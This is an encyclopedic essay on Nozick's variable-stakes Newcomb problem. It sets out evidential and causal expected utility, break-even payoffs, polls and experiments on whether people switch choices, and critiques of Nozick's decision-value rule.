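# Nozick's variable-stakes Newcomb problem and the case for decision-value

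## Newcomb's problem and two kinds of expected utility

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose under uncertainty. You can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one, which is sure to contain a small sum. A reliable predictor has already put a larger sum in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. Philosophers have disagreed about the answer ever since, because two principles of choice that usually agree lead to opposite choices here.

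Two decades later, in his Tanner Lectures *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Nozick (1991) pointed out that people tend to change their choice when the sums of money change. He took this as a sign that nobody fully trusts either principle, and he proposed a rule he called decision-value, which gives some weight to both. The two lectures, given at Princeton, became the first two chapters of *The Nature of Rationality* (1993).

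### The boxes and the predictor

One box holds a visible amount, X, which is $1,000 in the standard version. The opaque box holds either M, which is $1,000,000, or nothing. You can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before you choose, a being whose predictions you trust almost completely predicts your choice. If it predicts one-boxing, it puts M in the opaque box. If it predicts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty. You know all this, and the being knows that you know it.

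The being doesn't have to be supernatural. In his comments for Martin Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 column in *Scientific American*, Nozick suggested imagining it as a graduate student from another planet who measures people's brain states to test a theory of human psychology. He also ruled out randomizing as a way around the problem by stipulating that the being leaves the opaque box empty if it expects you to decide by some random event, such as a coin toss.

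Let p be the being's accuracy, the probability that its prediction is right given whichever act you perform. Nozick uses p = 0.99 in his calculations.

| | Being foresaw one-boxing | Being foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | M = $1,000,000 (probability p) | $0 (probability 1 − p) |
| **Two-boxing** | M + X = $1,001,000 (probability 1 − p) | X = $1,000 (probability p) |

In the table, p is the probability that the being predicted correctly given whichever act you perform. This can differ from the share of its predictions that come true, a point that Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, credit to the philosopher Isaac Levi. Suppose 1,000 people play. The being predicts that 100 will one-box, and 90 of them do; it predicts that the other 900 will two-box, and 810 of them do. Ninety percent of each kind of prediction comes true. But 180 people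 one-box in all, and the being predicted this for only 90 of them, so only half of the one-boxers find the million. The standard problem rules this case out by stipulating that p is high for both acts.

### Two arguments

Reading along the rows of the table gives what Nozick calls the expected-utility argument. If you take both boxes, the being has almost certainly foreseen it and left the opaque box empty, in which case you get only $1,000. If you take just the opaque box, the being has almost certainly foreseen that too and put $1,000,000 in it. So you should one-box.

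Comparing the two acts within each column gives the dominance argument for two-boxing. The being has already made its prediction, so your choice cannot affect whether the million is in the box. If it is there, two-boxing gets you $1,001,000 and one-boxing gets you $1,000,000. If it isn't, two-boxing gets you $1,000 and one-boxing gets you nothing. Either way, you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. One act dominates another when it does better in every state of the world and the choice cannot affect which state obtains. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing in this sense, so you should two-box.

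According to Nozick, as reported in Gardner, someone who accepts the dominance argument fully expects to walk away with $1,000 and still thinks that two-boxing is the right choice. He therefore found it too simple to reply that the being would have foreseen the plan, as many of the readers who wrote to *Scientific American* did, because they took the argument as a plan to outwit the being.

### Two formulas

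Both arguments fit the framework of expected utility, in which an act's value is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The arguments differ in which probability they use.

The simplest option is to give each state of the world a single probability, whatever you do. This goes wrong in quite ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has the example of a student who reasons that he will either pass the exam or fail it, that studying is wasted effort in both cases, and that he had therefore better not study. Obviously he has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in a book of 1965, repaired the framework by weighting outcomes with their conditional probabilities, that is, their probabilities given the act. Nozick calls the result evidential expected utility:

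EEU(A) = P(O₁ | A) × u(O₁) + P(O₂ | A) × u(O₂) + … + P(Oₙ | A) × u(Oₙ)

Here the O's are the possible outcomes, u is the utility of each, and P(O | A) is the probability of O given that you do A. Evidential decision theory is the view that you should maximise EEU. If we let dollars stand in for utility (a distortion for sums this large, but a harmless one for the moment), the standard amounts with p = 0.99 give:

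EEU(one-boxing) = pM = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

EEU(two-boxing) = pX + (1 − p)(M + X) = X + (1 − p)M = $1,000 + $10,000 = $11,000

One-boxing has 90 times the EEU of two-boxing. It would still have the higher EEU if the being were much less accurate, because p only has to be above ½ + X/2M, which comes to 0.5005, barely better than chance. Many of the *Scientific American* correspondents worked out this threshold and saw no further problem.

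Causal decision theorists replace the conditional probability with one that measures what the act would bring about. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, which he wrote in 1972 just after discovering Nozick's puzzle, proposed an early formula of this kind:

CEU(A) = P(A > O₁) × u(O₁) + P(A > O₂) × u(O₂) + … + P(A > Oₙ) × u(Oₙ)

"A > O" stands for the conditional "if I were to do A, O would come about", and CEU is causal expected utility. Your choice has no effect on a prediction that the being has already made. So the probability that the million would be there if you one-boxed is the same as the probability that it would be there if you two-boxed, and both equal the probability that it is there now. Call that m. Then:

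CEU(one-boxing) = mM

CEU(two-boxing) = m(M + X) + (1 − m)X = mM + X

Two-boxing has the higher expected utility by exactly X, whatever m is. This calculation restates the dominance argument in terms of expected utility, which is why Stalnaker could say that Newcomb's problem leaves the principle of maximising expected utility intact.

The value of m depends on how likely a person thinks she is to one-box. If that probability is q, then m = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which for p = 0.99 lies between 0.01 and 0.99. If she is sure that she will two-box, m is 0.01 and her CEU for two-boxing is $10,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, the same as the evidential figure. The two theories therefore agree about how much she should expect to get, but they disagree about the value of one-boxing, which is $990,000 by the evidential formula and $10,000 by the causal one. Stalnaker concluded that, having two-boxed, you should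 happily bet that the opaque box is empty, but you have no reason to wish you had chosen otherwise, because one-boxing would have changed the fair odds on that bet without changing what is in the box.

### Evidence without influence

One could object that the dominance argument depends on how you draw the table. If the columns are "the being predicted correctly" and "the being predicted incorrectly", neither act dominates, because one-boxing is better by $999,000 if the being was right and two-boxing is better by $1,001,000 if it was wrong. A principled reason for preferring this table is that its columns are equally probable whichever act you choose, while the columns of the original table are not. This suggests a rule that you should use dominance when the probabilities of the states don't vary with the act, and otherwise maximise expected utility with conditional probabilities. This rule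 gives the right answer in the lazy student case, and it favours one-boxing.

Nozick formulated this rule in his 1969 essay and then rejected it because of cases like this one, which he retold for Gardner. A man knows that either S or T is his father, but not which. S carried a gene for a painful disease that kills people in their thirties, and all of S's children inherit it. T did not carry the gene. Anyone who inherits it also inherits a tendency towards the scholarly life. The man must decide between graduate school and professional baseball. He would be somewhat happier as an academic, whether or not he is going to die young. But choosing graduate school would be strong evidence that S is his father and that he therefore has the disease. Should he play baseball for that reason?

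Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and it is hard to disagree. The man's choice gives him good reason to revise his estimate of who his father is, but it has no effect on who his father is. The rule would still have him play baseball, since the probability of each state varies with the act. The structure closely matches Newcomb's problem, with freedom from the disease corresponding to the million and the pleasures of academic life to the $1,000.

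What Nozick concluded in 1969 was that the question to ask about a state is whether your act influences it. Conditional probabilities are a good guide to choice when they reflect such influence, as they do for the student. When they reflect none, and the principle of maximising conditional expected utility conflicts with dominance, dominance should prevail. That made Nozick a two-boxer. By his own later account he thought it absurd, at the time, to give any weight at all to what an act merely indicates. (He allowed one exception. According to Schmidtz and Wright, he found the case for one-boxing compelling if you know that the predictor is never wrong. Most causal decision theorists would not follow him there, since the extra $1,000 is available even then.)

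The disease case proves less than it first appears to. Nozick argued that an easy case can't by itself settle a similar hard one, because whatever makes one easy and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently. Anyone who offers the parallel must explain why the hard case is less clear, and that explanation must not itself justify a different decision. Nozick held one-boxers to the same standard. One of them had written that the situation is equivalent to making your choice first, in the open, and he too needed to explain why it doesn't look that way.

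If the gene produces a taste for scholarship, the man should already have learned most of what he could learn from his choice when he noticed that he would prefer graduate school. Choosing baseball won't remove that evidence that he has the gene. Nozick saw this problem in 1969 and admitted that he was unsure how to work out the details.

### The debate by 1991

That complication became one of the main defences of evidential decision theory. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a person who knows her own beliefs and desires gets no further evidence about the prediction from her choice, since the predictor relied on those same beliefs and desires. Once she takes them into account, the probability of the million is the same for both acts, and EEU also favours two-boxing. Philosophers call the inclination that provides this evidence a "tickle". If Eells is right, the two theories agree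 in Newcomb's problem, though his argument requires a good deal of self-knowledge.

Causal decision theorists had produced several versions of CEU. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed Stalnaker's proposal in 1978. It has trouble with chance, because there may be no fact about whether a coin would land heads if you tossed it. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis avoided this by building causation into the states, so that each state is a way in which outcomes might depend on your acts. You work out how good each act would be in each state, then average these values, weighted by how probable you think each state is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that all these versions favour two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, so the choice between them doesn't affect the calculation above.

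None of this persuaded committed one-boxers, whose simplest argument is that people who take one box end up rich. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the being rewards irrationality, and that a two-boxer who finds an empty box would have done even worse by leaving the $1,000 behind. Each side can explain the payoffs the other cites without changing its mind. Other philosophers argued that the problem was ill-defined or incoherent.

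In 1991, Nozick wrote that the controversy "continues unabated" and that no resolution had been completely convincing. He no longer thought it reasonable to place absolute confidence in any single line of reasoning about such cases, including his own from 1969. Howard Sobel, a causal decision theorist, had written to him objecting that the two sides were not on a par, because only the causal theorists had tried to diagnose their opponents' mistakes as well as argue for their own view. Nozick reported the objection in a footnote but did not change his assessment.

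Polls show no consensus on Newcomb's problem. Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American* that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 two-boxing, while the rest recommended some form of cheating or rejected the problem. Professional philosophers narrowly favour two-boxing. In the most recent PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 39.0% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.8% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Those percentages cover 1,071 people. Another 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know the issue well enough, more than for any other main question in the survey.

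## How the choice shifts when the amounts change

Those polls concern the standard amounts. Nozick observed in 1991 that the $1,000 had received little attention, and he considered what people would do if it were much smaller or much larger. His argument runs as follows:

1. If causal decision theory is right, you should two-box whenever the visible amount is above zero, however small it is.
2. If evidential decision theory is right, you should one-box whenever the visible amount is below (2p − 1)M, which is $980,000 when p = 0.99.
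3. Few people who two-box in the standard problem would still do so for $1, and few who one-box would still do so if the visible amount were $900,000.
4. So no one has complete confidence in the argument that he or she follows in the standard problem.

The step to the conclusion relies on an unstated assumption, that someone with complete confidence in an argument would follow it wherever it applies.

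### The break-even amounts

The causal claim follows because two-boxing's CEU is higher by exactly X. Nozick lowers X to one cent, and then to a 1/10,000 chance of one cent, and two-boxing still has the higher CEU. The causal break-even amount is therefore zero.

The evidential claim comes from comparing the two EEUs again, this time solving for X instead of p. One-boxing has the higher EEU when

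pM > X + (1 − p)M, that is, when X < (2p − 1)M.

Here are the results for several visible amounts, with p = 0.99 and M = $1,000,000:

| Visible amount | Advantage of two-boxing in CEU | Advantage of one-boxing in EEU |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $979,999 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $979,000 |
| $900,000 | $900,000 | $80,000 |
| $979,000 | $979,000 | $1,000 |

In the last row, which is the case Nozick uses, a consistent evidential theorist would give up $979,000 for an evidential advantage of $1,000.

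You can also hold the visible amount X at $1,000 and let the opaque amount M grow. The causal theorist still gains $1,000 by two-boxing. For the evidential theorist, one-boxing is better once M exceeds X/(2p − 1), about $1,020, and its advantage then grows almost dollar for dollar with M. If utility is linear in money, only the ratio of the two amounts affects the evidential verdict, so a billion against $1,000 gives the same verdict as a million against $1.

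Nozick credits two precursors in a footnote. Howard Sobel ended a 1988 paper on infallible predictors with a "limit" problem in which the visible amount rises from $1,000 to almost $1,000,000, but he did not consider lowering it. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson discussed changing the amount in the opaque box in 1979, but not the visible amount. Nozick added the idea of both raising and lowering the visible amount, which challenges both one-boxers and two-boxers.

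### Do people switch?

Nozick offers no data for his claim about what people would do. He writes that "few of us" would take both boxes for a dollar, or would feel comfortable leaving $900,000 behind, and leaves readers to check their own reactions. Most polls keep the amounts fixed, so they don't show whether the same people would choose differently for a dollar. In a 2016 reader poll in *The Guardian*, 53.5% of 31,854 votes were for one-boxing, according to the slides *Newcomb Paradox Again*. Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein collected all the polls they could find, and *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem* reports that philosophers lean towards two boxes and most other groups towards one.

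The most direct evidence is one sentence in a paper by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues. *The Evidentialist's Wager* reports that, in a study they ran with other co-authors, people were more likely to one-box when the stakes were higher for evidential than for causal decision theory. It gives no sample size, amounts or percentages. The result supports the claim that stakes can shift a group's choices, but such a shift can occur when only a minority switch, and Nozick needs nearly everyone to switch.

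Carl Shulman tried to measure the switching point on LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in decision theory. His post *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem* calls the 1000:1 ratio of the standard amounts arbitrary, and points out that someone who gives one-boxing theories only a 1 in 10 chance of being right might one-box at 1000:1 but not at 2:1. An answer to the standard problem therefore doesn't reveal which theory a person thinks best. Among 31 specialists in decision theory in an earlier PhilPapers survey, 19 accepted or leaned towards two-boxing and 8 towards one-boxing, a majority far short of 1000 to 1. (One commenter recalled half-writing a paper with MacAskill on this and related points before finding that Nozick had got there first.)

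Shulman then asked readers for the lowest payoff ratio at which they would one-box. His follow-up, *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, reports the answers as levels of confidence. A majority had at least 99% confidence in one-boxing, and 77% had at least 80%. Someone who weighs the two theories by her confidence in them would, at 99%, one-box until the amounts were nearly equal. Most of these respondents therefore said they would do this, although Nozick thought few people would.

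I wouldn't put much weight on that, and neither did Shulman, who called the poll a weak test.

 

In the forum's 2012 survey, one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers 726 to 78. Shulman's comments also left unclear whether the ratios were in dollars or utility. Five respondents chose 1:1, where there is nothing to gain by one-boxing, and at least one of them meant "all the way down to 1:1". Another reader's reaction seems closer to what Nozick had in mind. This confident one-boxer was asked about a case with only $1,500 at stake in the opaque box and a predictor that had been right 999 times out of 1,000. The reader replied that two-boxing was the choice there and that the crossover point was uncertain, but later switched to one-boxing.

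Even if most people switch, some may still have complete confidence. Nozick moves from "few" to "no one" without comment. The weaker conclusion, that most people lack complete confidence, would still be interesting, but there are several other possible explanations for the switching.

### Accuracy and the value of money

A one-boxer who takes both boxes when the visible box holds $900,000 may trust the predictor less than Nozick stipulates. The evidential break-even amount falls by $20,000 for each percentage point of accuracy lost. At p = 0.95 it is $900,000, so anyone who takes "highly accurate" to mean less than 95% should two-box at that amount on purely evidential grounds.

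Schmidtz and Wright put the predictor's accuracy at 90% and argue that anyone with absolute confidence in expected-utility reasoning would one-box even with close to a million in the visible box. But at 90% accuracy, the break-even amount is $800,000. With $900,000 in the visible box, one-boxing has an EEU of $900,000 and two-boxing has an EEU of $1,000,000, so a fully confident evidential theorist would take both boxes.

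Nozick grants that utility is not linear in dollars over this range, but he thinks this distorts the problem little because it mainly reduces the utility of getting M + X. That reduction makes two-boxing slightly worse, but a larger effect favors it. For most people, $900,000 is nearly as good as $1,000,000, and two-boxing guarantees the $900,000, while one-boxing carries a 1% risk of getting nothing.

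How much this matters depends on the utility curve. If someone has $10,000 of prior wealth and her utility is the logarithm of her total wealth, her break-even amount at p = 0.99 is about $947,600, so she should still one-box at $900,000. The break-even amount would fall to $900,000 only if she started with about $56. But logarithmic utility implies fairly mild risk aversion. If she has $10,000 and her utility is −1/wealth, which corresponds to a degree of risk aversion that economists commonly assume, the break-even amount drops to about $492,000.

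People also tend to value certainty for its own sake. In his first lecture Nozick discusses this "certainty effect", in which the step from a 0.9 to a 1.0 chance of something counts for more than the step from 0.8 to 0.9. It would favour two-boxing at $900,000 as well. (Certainty about the predictor seems to have a similar pull. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to think it matters whether the predictor is infallible, and that the intuition comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion.)

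So the $900,000 case is weak evidence about anyone's confidence in evidential reasoning. A visible amount of $300,000 would make a better test. With linear utility, evidential reasoning would favor two-boxing there only if you thought the predictor was less than 65% accurate. At p = 0.99, it would favor one-boxing even with the steeper of the two utility curves.

None of this affects the $1 case. The dominance argument assumes only that more money is better than less, so it holds for any predictor accuracy and any utility curve on which an extra dollar has some value.

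### Giving up a dollar

Too little is at stake in the $1 case. A causal theorist who leaves the dollar behind makes a mistake by her own standards, but she loses only a dollar. She might do it out of indifference or because she enjoys the gesture.

An experiment designed to study something else provides some evidence for this. In *AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered people a sure $1 in one box and either $3 or nothing in the other. When participants believed that an AI system had filled the second box according to its prediction of their choice, between 41% and 45% took only that box. In the control conditions, a random device filled it, so taking both boxes was better on either theory, but 26% of people in one study and about 15% in another still gave up the sure dollar. Some people who one-box when a dollar is at stake will do so whatever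 they think about decision theory.

Even the one-boxing under AI prediction fits the evidential formula badly. With these amounts, one-boxing has the higher EEU only if the predictor's accuracy is above two-thirds, but participants on average estimated it at 62% or 63%. The estimates of one-boxers and two-boxers did not differ significantly. Naito and Shirado did not vary the amounts, so their results don't show how many people would switch.

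Still, triviality can't be the whole explanation. If you saw a dollar on the floor, you might not bother to pick it up, but you wouldn't normally feel that there was a reason to leave it there. Nozick's two-boxer does feel that there is a reason to leave the dollar in the box, so something must count in favour of one-boxing, however slightly. It could be the pleasure of walking out with a closed box and believing that it contains a million. Causal decision theory would count that pleasure because the act causes it, and it could easily be worth more than a dollar. Nozick mentions effects of this kind, but warns that the happiness a belief brings is not a reason to hold it.

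Raising the amount in the opaque box avoids most of these difficulties. If the visible amount stays at $1,000 while M rises to $1 billion, a two-boxer who switches to one-boxing gives up $1,000 by her own reasoning, and few people would do that out of indifference.

### Doubt about causation

A more serious rival explanation is that people who switch doubt the facts of the case, without necessarily doubting any theory. Nozick stipulates that your choice has no influence on what is in the box. Schmidtz and Wright find this hard to believe when the predictor is nearly always right, and if we have only Nozick's word for it, "$1 million is a lot to bet on it". They imagine the opaque box on a stage at the far end of an auditorium. Someone is thumping around underneath, and you know that the predictor moonlights as a stage magician. You might then no longer be sure that nothing you do can affect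 the contents.

They compare the one-boxer's reasoning to that of someone who eats mushrooms, falls ill and blames the mushrooms. The inference is invalid, but avoiding mushrooms is sensible if there is other food. If the alternative is starvation, the same person will want better evidence before giving up mushrooms. How readily we act on a suspected causal link depends on what we would lose by doing so.

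This idea is easy to make precise. Suppose that a causal decision theorist has credence q that her choice influences the contents of the box, so that they match her choice with probability p. With credence 1 − q she thinks that it has no influence, and that the million is there with probability m whatever she does. Then:

CEU(one-boxing) = qpM + (1 − q)mM

CEU(two-boxing) = q(1 − p)M + (1 − q)mM + X

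The terms containing m cancel, so she should one-box when q(2p − 1)M > X. Her break-even value of X is q times the value under evidential decision theory.

With p = 0.99 and a possible $1 million, one-boxing requires a q above about one in a million when the visible amount is $1, 0.001 when it is $1,000, and 0.92 when it is $900,000. Someone with a q of one in 10,000 would two-box in the standard problem but one-box if the visible amount were under $98. Someone with a q of one half would one-box in the standard problem and switch to two-boxing at $490,000. Both are completely confident in causal decision theory, and both switch just as Nozick describes. His most extreme example, a 1/10,000 chance of a cent, weakens his case because a q of about one in a trillion is then enough to justify one-boxing.

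Nozick could reply that the problem stipulates q = 0, so anyone with a higher q is answering a different question. That is a fair point about what the theories imply. But his claim that people switch is about how they actually respond, and a person can accept a stipulation for the sake of argument while intuitively still treating q as higher than one in a million. Her doubt isn't necessarily foolish, either. Price and Liu, in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, take seriously the possibility that the causal facts in Newcomb's problem are not what they seem. If declining the $1,000 causes the predictor to have put the million in the box, causal decision theory recommends one-boxing too.

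Schmidtz and Wright test their diagnosis by imagining that the opaque box becomes transparent. They would then take both boxes, and they say the only thing that has changed is their confidence that the contents don't depend on the choice. But the evidence has changed too. Once you can see the contents, your choice tells you nothing more about them, so evidential decision theory also favours two-boxing. Their other example is better. You are walking out of the door with the closed box under your arm when someone runs up and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. If the predictor foresaw your response to this offer, taking the bill is still bad news about the box, but the idea that you could influence the contents seems far-fetched. They say that taking the money is uncontroversial. A committed evidential theorist would disagree, but the case does suggest that much of the appeal of one-boxing comes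 from a sense that the choice influences what is in the box.

Schmidtz and Wright also accept Nozick's conclusion that we have no absolute confidence in any decision procedure. They cite as evidence the way choices shift when the amounts change, but their own diagnosis of that shift makes the evidence much weaker.

### Experiments on belief in influence

Several experiments with fixed amounts bear on whether people one-box because they suspect that their choice influences the prediction. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews the earlier ones. MacCrimmon and Larsson found in 1979 that 17 of 19 participants one-boxed, but it was unclear whether they understood that their choice could not affect the prediction. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky replaced the mysterious predictor with a computer program that relied on an existing database. Of their 40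 participants, 65% one-boxed. Shafir and Tversky attributed this to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence an outcome without believing that they can.

*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* then reports two new experiments set on a game show. The host offers you $1,000. A machine that has made two million predictions without error has already sent $1,000,000 to your bank account if it predicted that you would refuse. Refusing corresponds to one-boxing and taking the money to two-boxing. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 people refused (84.8%). In the second, 61 of 92 took the money (66.3%).

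The second version added a sentence saying that the machine collects information about you before the show and bases its prediction on that information. This was meant to discourage belief in backward causation, the idea that your later choice causes the earlier prediction. The second version also had four comprehension questions instead of two, including questions about what happens when the machine is wrong, and its participants came from a different website. The paper's explanation is that people tacitly treat a very strong correlation as a causal connection, and that they two-box once something stops them from doing so.

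That is the sort of doubt that would make a causal theorist switch, but the evidence for it is indirect. Three things changed at once, and participants weren't asked whether they thought their choice could influence the money. Each experiment also excluded about 71% of recruits for failing checks or comprehension questions. The paper suggests that the extra questions mattered more than the extra sentence, since Shafir and Tversky had included similar information and still found a majority for one-boxing. Questions about a mistaken prediction might remove people's belief that their choice could influence the money. They might equally just draw attention to the dominance argument and lead people who already accepted the causal facts to give it more weight.

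Another result raises a problem for Nozick's talk of "the argument he or she follows". A causal theorist should two-box but hope to learn that she had one-boxed, because that would mean she was probably rich. But when people in the second experiment were asked to imagine waking up with no memory of their choice, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had two-boxed. They don't seem to have been following causal decision theory as philosophers understand it, so their choices may be weak evidence of how confident anyone is in it.

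The philosopher Dilip Ninan has argued, as the same paper recounts, that a small credence that the choice influences what is in the box explains one-boxing without any evidential intuitions. He also argues that the intuition disappears in medical cases with the same structure, such as Nozick's example of the inherited disease. Hardly anyone is tempted to give up an academic career to avoid having a father with the disease. If people gave independent weight to what their acts indicate, they should feel some temptation there too, and more as the disease gets worse. If they feel none, the likelier explanation is that they understand how inheritance works but not how the predictor works.

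## Decision-value: the formula and what it implies

Nozick's own explanation for the switching is that people give some weight to both theories, and he turned this into a rule of choice. Let Wc be the weight that a person gives to causal expected utility and We the weight that she gives to evidential expected utility. The decision-value of an act A is then

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A)

and she should choose the act with the highest decision-value. Nozick introduces the weights as degrees of confidence in the two theories, but goes on to treat them as measures of the legitimate force of each. The arithmetic is the same either way. He doesn't require the weights to add up to one, because someone might think that both theories are wrong for a given case. But only their ratio affects which act comes out ahead, so the examples below use weights that sum to one.

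### Break-even amounts

Two-boxing is better by X in CEU, and one-boxing is better by (2p − 1)M − X in EEU. One-boxing therefore has the higher decision-value when

We × [(2p − 1)M − X] > Wc × X, that is, when X < We(2p − 1)M.

The break-even amount under decision-value is the evidential break-even amount multiplied by We. It has the same form as q(2p − 1)M, the break-even amount for a causal theorist who suspects that her choice influences the box. So you can't tell from someone's switching point alone whether she gives weight to evidential reasons or suspects that her choice has this influence.

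With p = 0.99 and M = $1,000,000, the rule gives these choices:

| We | Break-even amount | Choice at $1 | Choice at $1,000 | Choice at $900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| 0.0005 | $490 | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| 0.1 | $98,000 | One box | One box | Two boxes |
| 0.5 | $490,000 | One box | One box | Two boxes |
| 0.95 | $931,000 | One box | One box | One box |

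The person in the second row is Nozick's typical two-boxer, who switches to one-boxing when the visible amount is only a dollar. She also switches if the visible amount stays at $1,000 and the opaque stake, M, rises above about $2.04 million.

Nozick says that people disagree about the standard problem because they use different weights. But two-boxing there requires an evidential weight (We) below about 0.00102. If people's weights were spread evenly between zero and one, about one person in a thousand would two-box, yet two-boxing was the most popular answer among philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. For Nozick's explanation to fit that result, a large share of philosophers would have to give evidential reasons almost no weight, which is hard to reconcile with his view that each principle must get its due.

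Part of the trouble comes from treating dollars as utility. Suppose someone has $10,000 and expects to two-box. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, she can give evidential reasons a weight of up to about 2% and still two-box in the standard problem. If her utility is −1/wealth, the limit is about 9%. These limits are more plausible, but she still has to give causal reasons more than 90% of the weight.

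Nozick's position implies that anyone who thinks evidential reasons deserve a tenth of the weight should one-box in the standard problem, on any of these utility curves. This makes it more definite than a 2002 Slate essay, written just after his death, suggested by calling it "unhelpful".

### Choosing the weights

Nozick offers no theory of how large the weights should be. He allows them to differ between types of decision, or to vary along some dimension, with one principle becoming more plausible as the other becomes less so. He would welcome a theory that restricted them, but points out that Bayesian reasoning has a similar gap, since it includes rules for revising probabilities given new evidence but none for choosing the priors.

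Nozick thinks experience could correct the weights, just as it can correct a bad prior. He imagines pills that turn people into consistent followers of one theory or the other. If people will face many Newcomb problems with large payoffs, taking the evidential pill will have better effects, so causal decision theory itself recommends it. If they will instead face many cases like the inherited disease, a consistent evidential theorist will keep giving up real benefits to avoid bad news, so evidential decision theory recommends the causal pill. Nozick infers that there may be no principle that is best in every world, and that we should want parameters we can adjust to the world we are in.

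A causal theorist can accept all of this and still give evidential reasons no weight when she chooses between one box and both. Taking the pill early enough affects what later predictors do, but leaving the $1,000 behind can't change what a predictor has already done. The pill example shows that becoming an evidential reasoner can be beneficial, but it doesn't show that evidential reasons are good ones.

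In his 1994 review of *The Nature of Rationality* for the London Review of Books, the philosopher Ian Hacking doubted that balancing the two principles would help. He wrote that give and take is a good maxim for getting along with other people, but asked whether it removes intellectual confusion. He also thought Nozick had picked a discouraging precedent in Rudolf Carnap. In 1952 Carnap described a continuum of methods for predicting the future, from jumping to conclusions to ignoring all evidence, and left each rational person to find a comfortable point on it. Hacking regarded that as the last stage of a failed attempt to justify induction.

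*Robert Nozick*, a review of a collection of essays on his work, points out that Nozick generally didn't reply to critics. He did write to the London Review of Books, but to contest what Hacking had said about evolution. The best reply on his behalf is probably that a continuum can correctly describe what people disagree about even if nobody knows which position on it is right. Nozick expected theorists to keep disagreeing about the weights. Still, Hacking has a point, because Nozick himself had said that the task was to understand exactly what is wrong with one of the two arguments, and decision-value abandons that task by treating both as partly sound.

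The doctoral dissertation *Rationality and the Paradoxes of Decision Theory* (1996) goes further, arguing that such paradoxes arise because rational choice theory takes preferences as given, confines reason to finding means, and identifies the best means with the highest expected utility. It concludes that no version of the theory, including Nozick's, can capture all of an agent's reasons. Nozick could answer that he also rejects the third assumption, since he combines two kinds of expected utility precisely because neither captures every reason. But he leaves the weights to the agent, much as the theory leaves preferences, so reason gives little guidance on them either.

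The freedom to choose weights also affects whether anyone can test the account. Nozick says it has testable consequences for the behaviour of people who follow it. It does make quite precise predictions if the weights are fixed and utility is linear. Someone who switches at $98,000 in the example above has a We of 0.1, so she should switch at $50,000 if the predictor's accuracy falls to 0.75, and at $980,000 if the opaque stake rises to $10 million. If she one-boxes at some visible amount, she should also one-box at every smaller amount.

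If the weights can change from case to case, almost any pattern of choices is compatible with the rule. Nozick comes close to saying this when he writes that each type of situation "would be fitted by some DV structure or other". His argument from switching works only if the weights stay fixed when the amounts change. Otherwise a person could be completely confident in causal decision theory at $1,000 and in evidential decision theory at $1, without ever mixing the two. It seems reasonable to assume fixed weights, but Nozick gives no argument for it.

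### Counting causes twice

Nozick noticed a flaw in the formula. Studying would help the lazy student pass, and this benefit raises both the CEU and the EEU of studying. The formula therefore multiplies it by Wc + We, but multiplies a benefit that an act merely indicates by We alone, because that benefit appears only in EEU. Nozick asks whether the evidential term should cover just the part of the probabilities that doesn't derive from causal influence.

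He doesn't write down a corrected formula. One way to read the suggestion is to let We multiply only the difference between the two expected utilities:

DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × [EEU(A) − CEU(A)]

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is still better by X in the causal term. The visible amount drops out of the bracketed term because two-boxing causes you to get it, so that term favours one-boxing by the full (2p − 1)M. The break-even amount becomes (We/Wc)(2p − 1)M.

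For small values of We, this makes little difference. When We is 0.1, the break-even amount rises from $98,000 to about $109,000. With equal weights it doubles, from $490,000 to $980,000, which is the figure for pure evidential decision theory. This is because the formula can be rearranged as (Wc − We) × CEU + We × EEU, and the causal term disappears when the weights are equal.

If We is larger than Wc, the formula counts CEU against an act, which leads to absurd results. With We at 0.6 and Wc at 0.4, the break-even amount is $1.47 million. Someone with those weights would leave $1.2 million in the visible box to take an opaque box that can't hold more than $1 million, a choice evidential decision theory would never recommend.

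So this reading makes sense only if We is no larger than Wc. Within that limit, the original formula would also recommend any choice this reading recommends, given some other weights. Removing the double counting changes what a given pair of weights means, and "equal weight" is a much less neutral phrase than it sounds.

### The disease case again

Nozick once thought it absurd to give evidential reasons any weight in the case of the man choosing between graduate school and baseball, but he now accepts that they have some.

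The concession is larger than it may look. Let G be what the man gains from an academic life, L what he loses if he has the disease, and d the difference his choice makes to the probability that he has it. Graduate school is better by G in CEU, but only by G − dL in EEU. With weights that sum to one, he should play baseball whenever We × dL is greater than G. If the disease is 1,000 times as bad as the academic life is good, and d is 0.98, he should play baseball at any We above 0.00102. This is the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem, so anyone whose weights lead her to one-box in the standard problem should give up graduate school here if she keeps those weights. For any positive We, however small, he should play baseball if the disease is bad enough.

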